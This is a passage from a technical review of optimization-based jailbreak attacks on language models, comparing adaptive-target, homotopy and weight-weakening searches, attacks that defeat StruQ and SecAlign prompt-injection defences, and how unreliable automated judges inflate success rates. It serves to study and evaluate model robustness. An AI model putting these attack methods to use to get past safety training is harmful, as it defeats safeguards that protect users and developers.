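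PAP, which has no target, did as well as the new attack under the second judge, HarmBench's classifier. PAP has a language model rewrite the request to sound legitimate, and it computes no gradients. Under that classifier, it averaged 64% on AdvBench and tied with the new attack at 62.5% on a set of HarmBench requests. Under GPTFuzzer, it scored only 25% on AdvBench. Being able to rewrite the whole request may matter more than searching for a better target, but it is hard to be sure when the two judges differ so much on what counts as harmful.

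Huang and colleagues also ran the experiment missing from the main DJA comparison. They removed the first stage, aimed for a fixed affirmative prefix, and kept the rest of the attack the same. GPTFuzzer's average over four models was 63% for the fixed prefix and 80% for the full attack. The independent judge's averages were 47% and 59%, but the full attack did better on only two models. It tied on Llama-3.1 and did worse on Mistral, at 67% against 79% for the fixed prefix.

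Even this result is uncertain, because the paper's main results give different figures for the full attack, 80% for Llama-3.1 and 85% for Mistral under the independent judge. With those figures, the adaptive target scores higher on all four models. The fixed prefix scores lower on average with either set of figures, by about 12 or about 17 points, much less than the lead DJA reports over its rivals.

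### The age and size of the models

Geisler and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and early 2024, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The AdvPrefix experiments used models that are nearly as old, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Xiu and colleagues covered a wider range, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and included some recent families, but the recent models are mostly small, such as Qwen3.5 at up to 9 billion. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B took the most rounds to attack, averaging 65 per request.

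Model size alone is a poor predictor of how many rounds DJA needs. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, its average ranged from 1.59 rounds on Llama-3.1-8B to 55.35 on Gemma-7B. Training seems to matter more. DJA needed about three times as many rounds on MiMo-7B-RL, which was trained with reinforcement learning, as on the base model it was built from.

These attacks need access to a model's parameters, so outsiders can't run them directly on commercial systems, although the developers could. None of these four studies ran a search on a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues did test prompts from smaller models on two larger ones, with GPTFuzzer as the judge. On Llama-3-70B, prompts from their adaptive attack succeeded on 35% of AdvBench requests, compared with 17% for prompts from AdvPrefix, which searches with a fixed target. On DeepSeek-R1, the largest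 model in any of these tests at 671 billion parameters, the AdvPrefix prompts did better, succeeding on 31% of requests compared with 21% for the adaptive attack.

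## Attacks that begin with an easier version of the problem

An attack can also find more failures without changing its target. Several research groups have kept a fixed target, usually the affirmative prefix, and started the search from an easier version of the problem. If the attack then finds many more failures, at least part of the original shortfall was a search gap.

### Weakening the model and working back

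GCG varies only the suffix $s$. *Functional Homotopy* also varies the model's weights $\theta$ and writes the prefix loss as $F(\theta, s)$.

They first keep a meaningless suffix $\bar{s}$ and change the weights to make the target more likely. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\eta$ for the step size, each update is

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \eta\,\nabla_\theta F(\theta_i, \bar{s})$$

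Gradient descent works well here because weights, unlike text, are continuous. The updates produce a chain of models, from the original $\theta_0$ to a weak $\theta_k$ that is easy to attack. The attack then finds a suffix for $\theta_k$, uses it as the starting point for a search on $\theta_{k-1}$, and continues back along the chain to $\theta_0$. The last suffix has to work on the original model, so a success exposes a real flaw in that model.

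This is continuation with the weights in place of $t$, and the target prefix stays the same at every stage. The search also uses the judge, because the goal at each stage is a response that the judge accepts, so a suffix that only produces the prefix isn't enough.

The researchers took two shortcuts. They weakened one copy of the model on all the test requests together, although the theory requires a separate chain for each request. They also used a binary search to choose which saved model to attack next, so neighbouring stages could be many updates apart.

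### Why direct search is hard

The researchers begin their case for solving an easier problem first by proving that prompt search is NP-hard. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions, each involving three variables. A two-layer network can compute whether the conditions hold, so finding an input that gives the desired output means solving the 3-SAT problem.

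The result describes the worst case among all possible networks, and a trained chat model need not resemble a logic puzzle. Vicuna and Mistral fall under the same theorem, yet plain random search broke each of them on at least 98.5% of requests within 500 steps. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular model is hard to attack, and it doesn't make a failed search stronger evidence that a model is safe.

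The second part of the case is that GCG's gradient poorly predicts the effect of swapping a token. The researchers took 20 requests and tested four suffix positions for each. At every position, they tried the entire vocabulary (32,000 tokens for three of the models and 128,256 for Llama-3) and ranked the tokens by their true loss. They compared this ranking with the gradient's, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. The gradient scored between 0.503 and 0.517 on the four models, while a random ranking scored about 0.50. For image classifiers, the corresponding figure usually exceeds 0.90.

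The researchers conclude that token gradients are only marginally better than chance. But their score may not reflect how useful gradients are to GCG, which draws its candidates from the top of the list. Two random orderings of 32,000 tokens share on average only 1% of their top 320, so a random ranking can score 0.50 only if the comparison depths average about halfway down the list. The score therefore depends little on the first few hundred tokens. A gradient could be useful there and still score close to chance overall.

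The attack results suggest that the gradient is useful. The researchers built a version of GCG that picks replacement tokens at random, and after 1,000 steps its success rate was 26 percentage points below ordinary GCG's on Llama-2 and 12 points below on Llama-3. Part of GCG's advantage comes from extra computation, since a gradient step takes 85% longer. Random search can take about 925 steps in the time GCG needs for 500, so comparing random search at 1,000 steps with GCG at 500 is roughly fair, though it slightly favors random search. On Llama-3 the two are then about level, with GCG at 44.5% and random search at 47.0%. On Llama-2, GCG still leads by 53.5% to 37.5%.

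### The same search with and without the homotopy

The main experiment used 200 requests, half from AdvBench and half from HarmBench, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge. The last two rows are the controlled comparison, because both attacks use random token replacement but differ in whether the search passes through weakened models.

| Attack | Llama-2 7B, 500 steps | Llama-2 7B, 1,000 steps | Llama-3 8B, 500 steps | Llama-3 8B, 1,000 steps |
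|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 53.5% | 61.5% | 17.0% | 19.5% |
| GCG | 53.5% | 63.5% | 44.5% | 59.0% |
| Random search | 28.0% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Random search with homotopy | 86.5% | 99.5% | 46.0% | 76.5% |

At 1,000 steps, the homotopy added 62 points on Llama-2 and 29.5 on Llama-3, which reversed their robustness ranking. Llama-2 looks more robust under plain random search, but the same search with the homotopy breaks it on all but one request. A search gap can therefore vary across models as much as a target gap, and can distort a ranking just as much.

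At 500 steps, the homotopy's result on Llama-3 is much less impressive. Its 46.0% is three requests ahead of GCG's 44.5%, which is no real difference. *Functional Homotopy* gives two figures for GCG on Llama-2, 63.5% in the main results and 69.5% in an appendix, so results for the same method can differ by 12 requests. On Mistral and Vicuna, every method reached at least 98% by 500 steps, so a better search could have added almost nothing, and the researchers stopped there.

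They also added the homotopy to the two baseline attacks. With it, GCG reached 99.0% on Llama-2 and 77.5% on Llama-3, about the same as random search with the homotopy, so the gradient hardly mattered once the search had a good starting point. But AutoDAN did worse on Llama-3 with the homotopy than without it. AutoDAN builds its prompts from a stock of hand-written ones, and the researchers attribute its weakness on Llama-3 to a lack of variety in what it can produce, which would limit how much a good starting point can help.

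### What the step count leaves out

Weakening the model takes computing time that the step count doesn't include, but the extra time is small when spread over a large test. The fine-tuning took about 20 minutes and served all 200 requests, or about six seconds per request, while a single attack took about an hour.

More seriously, the count excludes steps spent on intermediate models where the search failed. If the homotopy runs really took twice as many steps as reported, their 500-step results should be compared with random search at 1,000 steps. Homotopy would still be far ahead on Llama-2, at 86.5% against 37.5%, but a point behind on Llama-3, at 46.0% against 47.0%. The uncounted steps are therefore unlikely to account for homotopy's lead on Llama-2, but its lead on Llama-3 depends on how many there were.

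Using the test requests during weakening doesn't make any success less real, but the other attacks had no comparable preparation. A tester with new requests might also have to weaken the model again to do as well. The 99.5% is a lower bound for these 200 requests, not an estimate for others.

How much the model is weakened also matters. The researchers report that searches starting from less weakened models still reached a lower loss than GCG, but one such starting point led to success on only 13 of 25 hard requests, and another on only 6.

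The prefix also caused problems during the weakening stage. A model trained to give the affirmative prefix for a particular request often learned to produce that sentence and nothing useful after it, and the judge rejected the result. Changing the weights gives an optimizer far more freedom than changing 20 tokens does, so this is close to the case of a perfect optimizer with an inconsistent objective. Training on 8,000 examples from earlier red-teaming reduced the overfitting, but models close to the original remained harder to attack.

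Like GCG, the method needs access to the model's weights, and it also needs the ability to train them.

### A defence's own training as the path

Developers may already have a suitable chain of models, because they usually save copies while fine-tuning a model to resist attacks, and the early copies are easier to break. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, ran GCG on a series of such copies, starting each search from the suffix found on the previous one. They didn't need to weaken a model on the test requests, because the copies already existed from building the defence.

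They tested StruQ and a later defence, SecAlign, which both train a model to ignore instructions hidden in the text it is processing. An attack succeeded if the response began with a specified word. As in the earlier StruQ test, the attack's target was the same as the failure being measured. With no target gap and no need for a judge, any shortfall had to come from the search.

On Llama-3-8B with SecAlign, ordinary GCG succeeded on 6% of 50 samples. Across three models, going through the saved copies raised the success rate to as much as 96% against SecAlign and 100% against StruQ. Ordinary GCG barely improved when Yang and colleagues gave it the same total number of steps on each sample as their own method had used. *Functional Homotopy* lacks this control. In a second test, with 20 samples that each had a different hidden instruction and target phrase, going through the saved copies succeeded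 on 80% and ordinary GCG on 15% with equal steps.

An attacker may not need the saved copies. Yang and colleagues made 51 artificial ones by blending the weights of the undefended and defended models in different proportions. The attack using these copies worked on 18 of 20 samples (95% confidence interval 70% to 97%). They also optimized one suffix on a SecAlign model for many prompts at once and tried it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with a newer version of the defence. It succeeded 63.9% of the time, while a suffix from ordinary GCG never worked. Suffixes from the Mistral and Qwen models didn't work on Meta-SecAlign-8B either.

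In these results, a fixed-target search indicated near-total robustness in models that were almost completely vulnerable, even though the target was exactly right. This makes it harder to attribute low scores to fixed targets.

### Loosening the prompt instead of the model

Another way to make the problem easier is to let each position in the prompt temporarily hold a weighted mixture of tokens, which makes the search continuous. The mixtures must become single tokens by the end. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) describes a 2021 method that controls the mixing with a temperature. The mixture is nearly uniform at high temperatures and close to a single token at low ones.

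*Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tightens the limit on each mixture as the search improves, to avoid losing progress when the mixtures are converted back to tokens. The limit is $e^w$ tokens per position, where $w$ is the number of target tokens that the model currently predicts wrongly. With ten wrong, a position can mix about 22,000 tokens, which is hardly a restriction. With three wrong, the limit is about 20, and with none wrong it is one, which is an ordinary token. The limit adapts to the model, but the target is still a fixed affirmative prefix.

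On 520 AdvBench requests to Llama-2, this attack succeeded 96.2% of the time and GCG 53.8%, with slightly less computation than GCG's maximum. The attacks differ in many ways, including the new one's use of 16 parallel starting points, so that gap doesn't measure the value of gradual tightening. A separate test comes closer to measuring it by holding the limit at one, two or three tokens throughout. The success rates on Llama-2 were then 29.0%, 62.3% and 0.0%. On Vicuna, constant limits of two and three tokens succeeded 98.8% and 98.5% of the time, almost as often as the moving limit (99.8%). As with *Functional Homotopy*, the gradual approach helped mainly on the harder model.

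Hu and colleagues' method was less successful than GCG at making Llama-2 output an exact string, at 32.6% against 41.3%. They found that their search slowed down once the loss was low, and a version that switched to GCG for a short final run reached 75.4%. That combined version also succeeded 26.5% of the time on R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, where GCG scored zero. But TAP, an attack in which a language model rewrites the whole prompt, reached 76.5% on R2D2, so better suffix optimization had exposed only part of the model's vulnerability.

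### Schedules that start again

*LLM Security and Safety* (2026) uses "homotopy" as a metaphor for rewording a harmless prompt, in small steps, into the one the tester wants to use. This is not a continuation method, because a language model does the rewording and no optimizer solves a series of related problems.

*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) uses a schedule of up to four passes. The first pass aims for an ordinary affirmative prefix. If the response contains a refusal phrase, the next pass aims for the same prefix with a formatting cue added, and later passes use other cues. The model's response determines whether the search continues, but the researchers set the list of targets beforehand, so the scheme is closer to several fixed-target searches than to one with an adaptive target.

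Each pass also discards the previous solution and starts again from the original prompt. Li and colleagues chose this because they consider a solution that has just failed a poor place to start, and they say that the passes don't form one continuous search. Continuation, by contrast, uses the previous solution as a warm start because it has already worked on an easier problem.

Between the first pass and the fourth, the share of responses without a refusal phrase rose by 19 to 38 points on AdvBench and by 11 to 29 on HarmBench, across four models. Some of that rise could be luck, because every pass draws a new random response and only the failures get another try. Repeating the first target four times would show how much changing the target contributed. The researchers put more trust in their main measure, which requires two language models to agree that a response is harmful, but they don't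 break those results down by pass.

On that stricter measure, the full attack succeeded on 72% to 79% of AdvBench requests, compared with 8% to 38% for a version of GCG. But the two attacks searched different spaces. Li and colleagues' method adjusts the numerical vectors that represent the prompt inside the model, by amounts so small that the nearest text is still the original request. Typing that text would send the request without the adjustments, so the higher figure doesn't show that any typed prompt would succeed as often.

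## Does continuation theory explain the gains?

Adaptive targets and gradual searches both find failures that ordinary GCG misses, and continuation theory could explain both. An attack that revises its target may succeed because each target is only slightly harder to reach than the last, so the search always starts near a solution. This explanation rests on four premises:

1. Fixed-target searches fail on requests for which a successful prompt exists.
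2. Neighbouring problems in the series have solutions close to one another.
3. Attacks with adaptive targets follow such a series.
4. Their gains come from following it, and not from a better objective, more compute or lenient scoring.

The evidence for missed prompts is strong. The claims about adaptive targets do much worse.

### Did a successful prompt exist?

A search may fail because no working prompt exists. Another attack can rule this out by finding a working prompt in the same set of prompts. In *Functional Homotopy*'s test on Llama-2, direct random search failed on 125 of 200 requests. The same search failed on only one when it passed through weakened models, so direct search missed a working prompt in at least 124 of its 125 failures. On Llama 3, GCG with the affirmative prefix failed on 130 of 200 requests, and REINFORCE found working suffixes of the same length for at least 76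 of those.

The Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack (DJA) is a less clear case. Its suffixes on Llama-3 averaged about three tokens, and GCG can't return suffixes that short because it must return exactly 20 tokens. A DJA success therefore doesn't prove that a working 20-token suffix existed for GCG to find, though one probably did in most cases.

So the first premise is true, but it doesn't favour continuation over other explanations. A search can miss a working prompt because it gets stuck or because its target leads it somewhere else.

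### Are neighbouring solutions close?

*Functional Homotopy* argues that successful suffixes for neighbouring models should be similar because the models differ by a single training update. Counting how many tokens change between these suffixes would test this directly, but the paper's main evidence is indirect. Direct searches solved easy requests quickly and made little progress on hard ones, whereas the homotopy search progressed more evenly, which is the pattern a smooth path would produce.

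Any good starting suffix might also explain the gains. When Andriushchenko and colleagues started their searches from suffixes that had worked on easier requests, success on Llama-2 rose from about half to 100%, with no intermediate problems between requests. One could test whether the path matters by taking the suffix found on the weakest model directly to the original model and comparing the result with that of the full series.

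Closeness is harder to defend for adaptive targets. DJA can replace all 20 tokens of its target at once, and nothing limits how much this changes the current suffix's loss. The earlier guarantee that a prompt keeps working requires such a limit.

In an experiment designed for another purpose, Xiu and colleagues varied the temperature at which DJA samples its candidate targets, with a cap of 30 rounds. Low temperatures keep the targets near the model's usual responses, so they should work best if small steps explain the gains. But the highest temperature, 2.0, succeeded on all requests, and on over 80% of them within two rounds. Temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5 were slower and reached 98%, 95% and 98%. High temperatures also produce more varied candidates, which makes it more likely that at least one is harmful, so finding a good target seems to matter more than staying close to the model's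 usual responses.

### Which attacks follow a path

A continuation method solves a series of problems leading to a final problem set in advance, and starts each one from the solution to the one before. The attacks in the last two sections vary widely in how well they fit this description.

| Attack | What changes during the attack | Fit with continuation |
|---|---|---|
| *Functional Homotopy* | The model's weights, ending at the original model | Strict |
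| Yang and colleagues | The saved copy of the model, ending at the defended model | Strict, with larger steps |
| Hu and colleagues | How many tokens each position may mix, ending at one | Close, though the search's progress sets the pace |
| DJA | The target, taken from the model's responses | Partial: warm starts, but no set path or endpoint |
| Huang and colleagues | The target, edited from the model's response | Partial, for the same reason |
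| REINFORCE | The responses used to estimate one objective | None |
| AdvPrefix | Nothing except the prompt | None |
| *LLM Security and Safety* | The wording of a prompt | Metaphor only |

DJA resembles alternating optimization, which improves one variable while holding another still and then swaps them. Here the variables are the suffix $s$ and the target $r$. With $\mathcal{C}_m$ for the responses sampled in round $m$ and $\Phi$ for the scorer's rating, the two steps are:

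$$r_m = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{C}_m} \Phi(r), \qquad s_{m+1} \approx \arg\min_{s} \mathcal{L}(s;\, r_m)$$

In the textbook version, both steps improve the same function, so its value never gets worse. DJA's steps use different measures, so a target with a better score may have a much higher loss. This may be why one of its published runs went back to an outright refusal just before it succeeded. DJA also has no endpoint known in advance, because the last target is identified only when a response passes the scorer.

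Xiu and colleagues describe that run in terms that sound like continuation, saying that the harmful target from round eight was out of reach in round one. Their other published run fits this account poorly. Its first target was already a harmful answer, but the model refused, and the attack did not succeed until round seven.

Many DJA attacks are too short to have a path. On ten of the 40 models, including Llama-3-8B, the median number of rounds was one, so DJA succeeded with its first target on at least half the requests. On those requests, DJA was in effect a fixed-target search whose target came from the model itself.

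REINFORCE optimizes the same expected harm score at every step and changes only the sampled responses, whereas continuation changes the problem itself. Progress can still look gradual. In the run on Llama 3 that Geisler and colleagues trace, a random response turned harmful at step 7 and the model's most likely response at step 17. But every local search moves gradually, so this doesn't show that REINFORCE works by continuation.

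As a defender of the theory could point out, the loss the program computes does change, from mostly rewarding the affirmative prefix to mostly rewarding harmful responses. But nobody sets the course of that change in advance. The attack also starts with GCG's own target, which is hardly an easy problem if GCG's failures are what the theory has to explain.

The metaphorical use of continuation can look formal. *LLM Security and Safety* states in its introduction that the method needs no concept of distance and no optimization function, but later defines a function from the interval $[0,1]$ to prompts and limits the distance in meaning between neighbouring prompts. The paper also fixes the final prompt in advance, whereas continuation is used to find an unknown solution.

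### What REINFORCE's ablations isolate

Two sets of ablations by Geisler and colleagues provide the best evidence on where the gains come from. An ablation removes or swaps one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Both sets were run on Llama 3 8B, with GCG as the optimizer and a subset of 50 requests.

One set of experiments changed how GCG uses the objective. GCG normally uses a gradient to propose 512 changes to the suffix and a loss to choose among them. Either step can use the affirmative objective or REINFORCE. The researchers also tried proposing changes at random.

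Random proposals did worse than proposals guided by either gradient, but they still beat ordinary GCG by a large margin when REINFORCE was used to select the best candidate. That version had poorer candidates to choose from and no series of easier problems, so its advantage must come from how it scored prompts. The affirmative gradient also worked well with REINFORCE selection, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that 512 candidates are varied enough to include good ones whichever gradient guides the proposals.

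REINFORCE's gradient also seemed to help when the affirmative loss chose the winning candidate. This result is less convincing because every version that used REINFORCE anywhere also used it to choose which prompt from the run to submit. That choice strongly favours prompts whose most likely response the judge has already marked as harmful, whereas an ordinary GCG run can find a successful prompt and then lose it. This difference could also explain some of the random version's lead. Letting the judge choose ordinary GCG's final prompt too would show how much it matters.

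The other set of ablations built up the objective one response at a time:

| Responses in the objective | Success rate | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative prefix only (ordinary GCG) | 35% | 200 |
| Prefix and one random response | 36% | 50 |
| The same, with the prefix extended to 128 tokens | 34% | 50 |
| The same, plus the most likely harmful response so far | 56% | 50 |
| The same, plus the model's most likely response (full REINFORCE) | 73% | 200 |

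(The first and last rates can't come from 50 requests, where every rate is a multiple of 2%. They match the main results on all 200.)

Adding one random response made the target adaptive, because the objective then depended on what the model currently did, but success hardly changed. An objective that changes from step to step is evidently not enough, which counts against the idea that a moving target helps by creating a path. Success rose from 17 to 28 of the 50 requests when the objective kept a harmful response the model had actually produced.

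The random-response result is uncertain for two reasons. First, the full attack leaves out the random response when choosing among the 512 candidates, so that one unlikely answer doesn't derail the search. If the ablation did the same, it still used the affirmative prefix to choose which change to keep, and the random response could affect only which changes were proposed. Second, the sample is small. For 18 successes in 50, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 50%, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

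HarmBench scores the model's most likely response, which is also the response the full objective adds. Part of the rise to 73% in the last row may therefore come from targeting the exact output that HarmBench scores.

### Gains with no path

AdvPrefix is the simplest counterexample to the continuation account because its prefix is fixed before the search begins. Geisler and colleagues tested the prefix with both objectives on Llama 3 8B and on a version of it with circuit breakers, a defence that trains the model to disrupt its own harmful outputs.

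| Model | Default prefix, fixed | AdvPrefix, fixed | Default prefix, REINFORCE | AdvPrefix, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 70% | 73% | 81% |
| With circuit breakers | 2% | 14% | 23% | 48% |

On the undefended model, the better prefix adds 35 points and REINFORCE adds 38, but together they add only 46, so they seem to fix much the same problem. With circuit breakers, they add 12 and 21 points separately and 46 together, more than the sum. One plausible reason is that REINFORCE can do little until it has found a first harmful response, and on a hardened model the default prefix seldom leads to one.

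REINFORCE came closest to continuation in a further test on the defended model, which replaced the affirmative prefix with harmful responses from successful attacks on the undefended model. This goes from an easier problem to a harder one, though it carries over a response rather than a prompt. The attack succeeded on 50% of the requests for which attacks had worked on the undefended model. Even if it had failed on all the others, its overall success rate would be about a third, compared with 23% for the default prefix. But AdvPrefix did as well or better, succeeding on 48% of all requests without needing a successful attack on an easier model.

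### Compute and scoring

Extra compute doesn't explain REINFORCE's lead over GCG. In Geisler and colleagues' timing tests, a REINFORCE step took on average 9.4 times as long as an ordinary GCG step, so 500 REINFORCE steps took about as long as 4,700 ordinary ones. The earlier control run, in which ordinary GCG mostly did worse even with 5,000 steps, was therefore a fair comparison.

Scoring is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the gains. In the PGD experiments, one judge guided the search and another graded the results. On 128-token responses, REINFORCE's average gain over five models was 18 percentage points by the guiding judge's scores but only 9 by the second judge's. On Llama 3, the second judge's scores showed a 7-point loss. When the second judge scored up to 512 tokens, the average gain was 16 points and the gain on Llama 3 was 12. The search had evidently overfit to its own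 judge to some extent, but most of the improvement remained in the longer responses.

Two automated judges can also share the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against 6,442 human-verified labels and found that they overestimate how often attacks succeed. In tests under attack, the judges performed only slightly better than chance on average.

Lenient scoring could therefore inflate the gains, but that doesn't support continuation theory. REINFORCE and AdvPrefix improve on the default prefix without solving a series of easier problems, so any real gains must come mainly from the objective.

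Continuation therefore addresses the search gap, while a better objective addresses the target gap by changing which prompt counts as good. A better objective also helps the search, because a prefix that suits the model is easier to reach.

A success rate alone can't show which gap an attack has closed. On Llama 3, AdvPrefix reached a success rate of 70%, REINFORCE 73% and the homotopy search 76.5%, but the three attacks work differently and were tested on partly different requests. We can't tell from these figures whether REINFORCE and the homotopy search would succeed on the same requests, or whether combining them would succeed on many more.

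### An experiment that would separate the gaps

To find out, researchers would have to vary the objective and the search independently. The smallest useful design has four attacks, with a fixed or an adaptive objective and a direct or a gradual search. The adaptive objective could be REINFORCE, and the gradual search could pass through weakened copies of the model. Invented success rates show what each explanation predicts:

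| Explanation of the adaptive gains | Fixed, direct | Fixed, gradual | Adaptive, direct | Adaptive, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only an easier search | 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Only a better objective | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Some of each | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

The most informative comparison is between the two gradual searches. If adaptive targets help only by making the search easier, they should add nothing once the search is already gradual, but they should still help if they correct the objective.

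All four attacks would need the same requests, suffix length, starting suffix and rule for choosing the final prompt. They would also need equal total compute, including what is used to weaken the model, generate and judge responses, and make failed attempts on intermediate models. A fifth attack could take the suffix found on the weakest model and use it to start the search on the original, which would test whether the intermediate models contribute anything. Llama-2 would be a poor choice because the fixed prefix with gradual search already succeeds on 99.5% of requests, leaving almost no room for improvement.

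People who don't know which attack produced each response should do the scoring, using new responses that weren't part of the search. Scoring eight responses to each of 200 requests for four attacks would take 6,400 labels, about as many as *A Coin Flip for Safety* used. This would still give only a rough estimate of how much less the adaptive objective adds under gradual search than under direct search. With 200 requests per attack, the margin of error could be as large as 14 points, though using the same requests for every attack should reduce it.

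The closest study from 2026 seems to be *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a common framework for running text optimizers with interchangeable models, losses and search methods. Ben-Tov and Sharif compare 14 optimizers on jailbreaks at equal compute, and separately test ways of strengthening an attack, such as different losses. In both comparisons, some little-used methods beat the current defaults. But changing one component at a time only measures what it adds to a particular baseline, so the results don't show whether a better objective still helps after the search has improved. The optimizer families they cover also don't include a search through weakened models.

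*TAO-Attack* (2026) puts a new rule for choosing token changes into both GCG and I-GCG, which have different losses, and finds that each needs fewer steps and succeeds more often. This suggests that a better search can help regardless of the loss, but both losses have fixed targets, so the result doesn't cover methods without them.

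## Scoring errors and the case for keeping a fixed target

Better objectives seem to expose failures that the affirmative prefix misses, but a judge decides what counts as a failure. If adaptive attacks tend to produce responses that judges wrongly classify as harmful, part of their measured lead over fixed-target attacks comes from scoring errors. A fixed target also has the practical advantage that anyone can check for it in a model's output without a judge.

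### How a search exploits its judge

Every judge makes mistakes, and a search guided by the judge's scores will favour prompts that cause them. Suppose a judge overrates answers that sound eager but contain nothing useful. A search can then raise its score by eliciting either real help or eager nonsense, and the nonsense may be easier to elicit. GCG with an affirmative prefix can produce the same kind of answer, but it doesn't use the judge's scores, so it isn't steered towards that judge's mistakes. Sampling new answers to the final prompt corrects for lucky draws but not for the judge's mistakes, which the same judge will probably repeat.

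An attack can exploit a judge's errors without optimizing anything. Best-of-N (BoN) sends a model many randomly altered versions of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any response as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* ran it with up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, and its errors are independent, 10,000 harmless responses will produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. At one in 1,000, a false alarm is practically certain, and a model that refused every time would score as completely vulnerable.

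### What human labels show

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested five attacks on four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. The attacks were BoN, GCG, the REINFORCE version of GCG, plain requests with repeated sampling, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. People rated the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. They rated willingness to comply, so a response could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work.

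The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and got another 4,272 labels through a commercial service, for a total of 6,642. The paper also gives the total as 6,442, apparently by mistake. More importantly, it describes the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. Those percentages must be reversed, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642.

The labelled responses were not a random sample, because the researchers kept only those flagged by a judge based on *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). Without this filter, people would have spent most of their time labelling plain refusals. The judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that really are harmful) was only about 22% in this sample, although the StrongREJECT paper had reported state-of-the-art agreement with human ratings.

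Four other judges then classified a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, they did only slightly better. On responses to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Taking a vote among judges would not reliably fix this, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

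These judges perform near chance only on hard cases. A judge can score 900 obvious refusals correctly, get half of 100 difficult responses wrong, and still be 95% accurate overall. But an attack's measured success rate depends heavily on those 100 responses, so 95% accuracy gives little assurance that a comparison between attacks is right.

GCG and its REINFORCE version are the most useful pair for testing the objection because they share an optimizer and differ mainly in their objective. However, the paper's main comparison of success rates before and after correction covers only BoN, GCG and plain requests, not REINFORCE. Of these three, BoN has the highest rate before correction and the lowest after.

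The evidence comparing GCG and REINFORCE directly comes from one judge, JailJudge, on responses from Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one, was 0.64 for GCG and 0.48 for REINFORCE, where guessing would give 0.5. REINFORCE's responses were therefore harder to judge, as we would expect if the objection is right. But we can't tell from the AUROC how many of REINFORCE's successes were false, because that also depends on how many of the flagged responses were harmful.

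The researchers also found that human ratings of harmfulness did not consistently rise as attacks went on. The filter had probably removed most refusals from every stage, so the test couldn't detect an attack turning refusals into compliance, which is the main thing these attacks do. The optimization may therefore have had an effect that the ratings didn't measure.

### Correcting a success rate

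Let $A$ be the reported ASR and $p$ the judge's precision. Let $m$ be the share of unflagged responses that are in fact harmful. The true rate adds up the real successes among flagged responses and the missed ones among the rest:

$$\text{true rate} = A\,p + (1-A)\,m$$

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses only the first term. If a paper reports an ASR of 80% and the judge's precision is 50%, the corrected ASR is 40%. The scoring error (true rate minus reported rate) is then −0.40.

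Such a correction can reverse a comparison. Suppose a fixed-target attack has a reported ASR of 50%, and its responses are easy enough to judge that precision is 90%. Its corrected ASR would be 45%, compared with 40% for the adaptive attack above. The adaptive attack, which appeared to be 30 points ahead, would be 5 points behind.

Judge errors could explain REINFORCE's lead over GCG if the judge was sufficiently less precise on REINFORCE's responses. On Llama 3, where Geisler and colleagues reported 73% for REINFORCE and 35% for GCG, the lead disappears only if the judge's precision for REINFORCE was less than 48% of its precision for GCG. That would be a very large difference, and a second judge confirmed a smaller gain on the same model in their PGD experiments. On Vicuna, where the figures were 95% and 86%, a precision about 10% lower for REINFORCE would cancel the lead.

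The correction omits the formula's second term because nobody labelled the responses that the filtering judge had passed as safe. This can only lower the estimate, and it matters most when the reported ASR is low. If a model has a reported ASR of 5%, precision is 80%, and 10% of the unflagged responses are harmful, correcting for precision alone gives 4%, but the true rate is 13.5%. A study designed this way can therefore show that high scores are inflated, but it can't confirm that a model with a low score is safe, which is how developers use low scores when they cite them as evidence of robustness.

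Judges sometimes label harmful responses as safe. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that changing only the style of responses raised the share of harmful responses that some judges labeled safe (the false negative rate) by up to 0.24. Attacks aimed at the judge made some judges label every harmful response safe. An adaptive attack that produces answers in an unusual style could therefore have real successes scored as failures, as well as failures scored as successes.

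### Random verdicts and repeated attempts

Some judges are also inconsistent. A language-model judge that samples its verdict can flag a response once and pass it the next time. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) measured how much this affects ASR. It tested BoN, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo (a multi-turn attack) on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as judges.

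Their stricter measure counts an attack as successful only if the judge returns ten harmful verdicts out of ten. Compared with a single verdict, this lowered ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 set-ups they tried. PAIR, for instance, fell from 96% to 80%. At a judge temperature of zero, which makes the judge always pick its likeliest verdict, the two measures agreed exactly. Raising the temperature to 1 cut Crescendo's ten-verdict rate from 86% to 32%. (The paper's introduction says that a higher temperature inflates single-verdict rates by up to 54 points, but in the results the 54 points are this fall.)

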